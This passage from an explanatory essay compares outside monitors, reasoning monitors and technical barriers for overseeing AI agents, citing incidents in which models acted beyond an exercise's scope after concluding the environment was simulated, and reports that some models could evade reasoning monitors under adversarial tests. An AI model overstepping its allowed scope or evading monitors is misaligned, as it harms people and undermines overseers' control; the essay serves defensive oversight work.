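An outside monitor isn't trying to finish the task and hasn't spent hours working on it. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the security classifiers that accompany its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents. Auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two. These tests used known incidents, and monitors that Anthropic developed afterwards may do less well on new kinds of incident.

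Some monitors read the model's reasoning after a run, looking for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because its reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and that nobody was suffering real harm. They repeated the executor's mistake even though they were separate from it. Auto mode withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier to avoid this.

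Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also become less useful if models can evade them. OpenAI reports that models of Astra's class could do so under adversarial conditions, though mainly in tests that instructed them to try. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists monitoring of tool-use sessions and stricter isolation among the restrictions OpenAI has introduced.

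The executor still has one important advantage over a monitor that sees only its commands, which is that it also knows what it has read. The research model examined the machine and found that a cloud account had nothing to do with its exercise. Such a monitor could not have recognised the attack as a departure without knowing which machines were in scope, because the exercise called for attacks. Similarly, an agent that has read a recall notice can stop an order that looks normal to a monitor.

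The two are best used together, with either able to stop the plan and neither able to overrule the other. But the monitor will add little if it accepts the agent's explanation whenever the agent is confidently wrong.

A physical or technical barrier doesn't depend on anyone recognising that the situation has left the template. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The clinic can't cut its agent off from vendors, but it could set its payment software to refuse any product code on the recall register. That would stop the purchase of the recalled gloves even if the agent had concluded that the notice was about a different lot.
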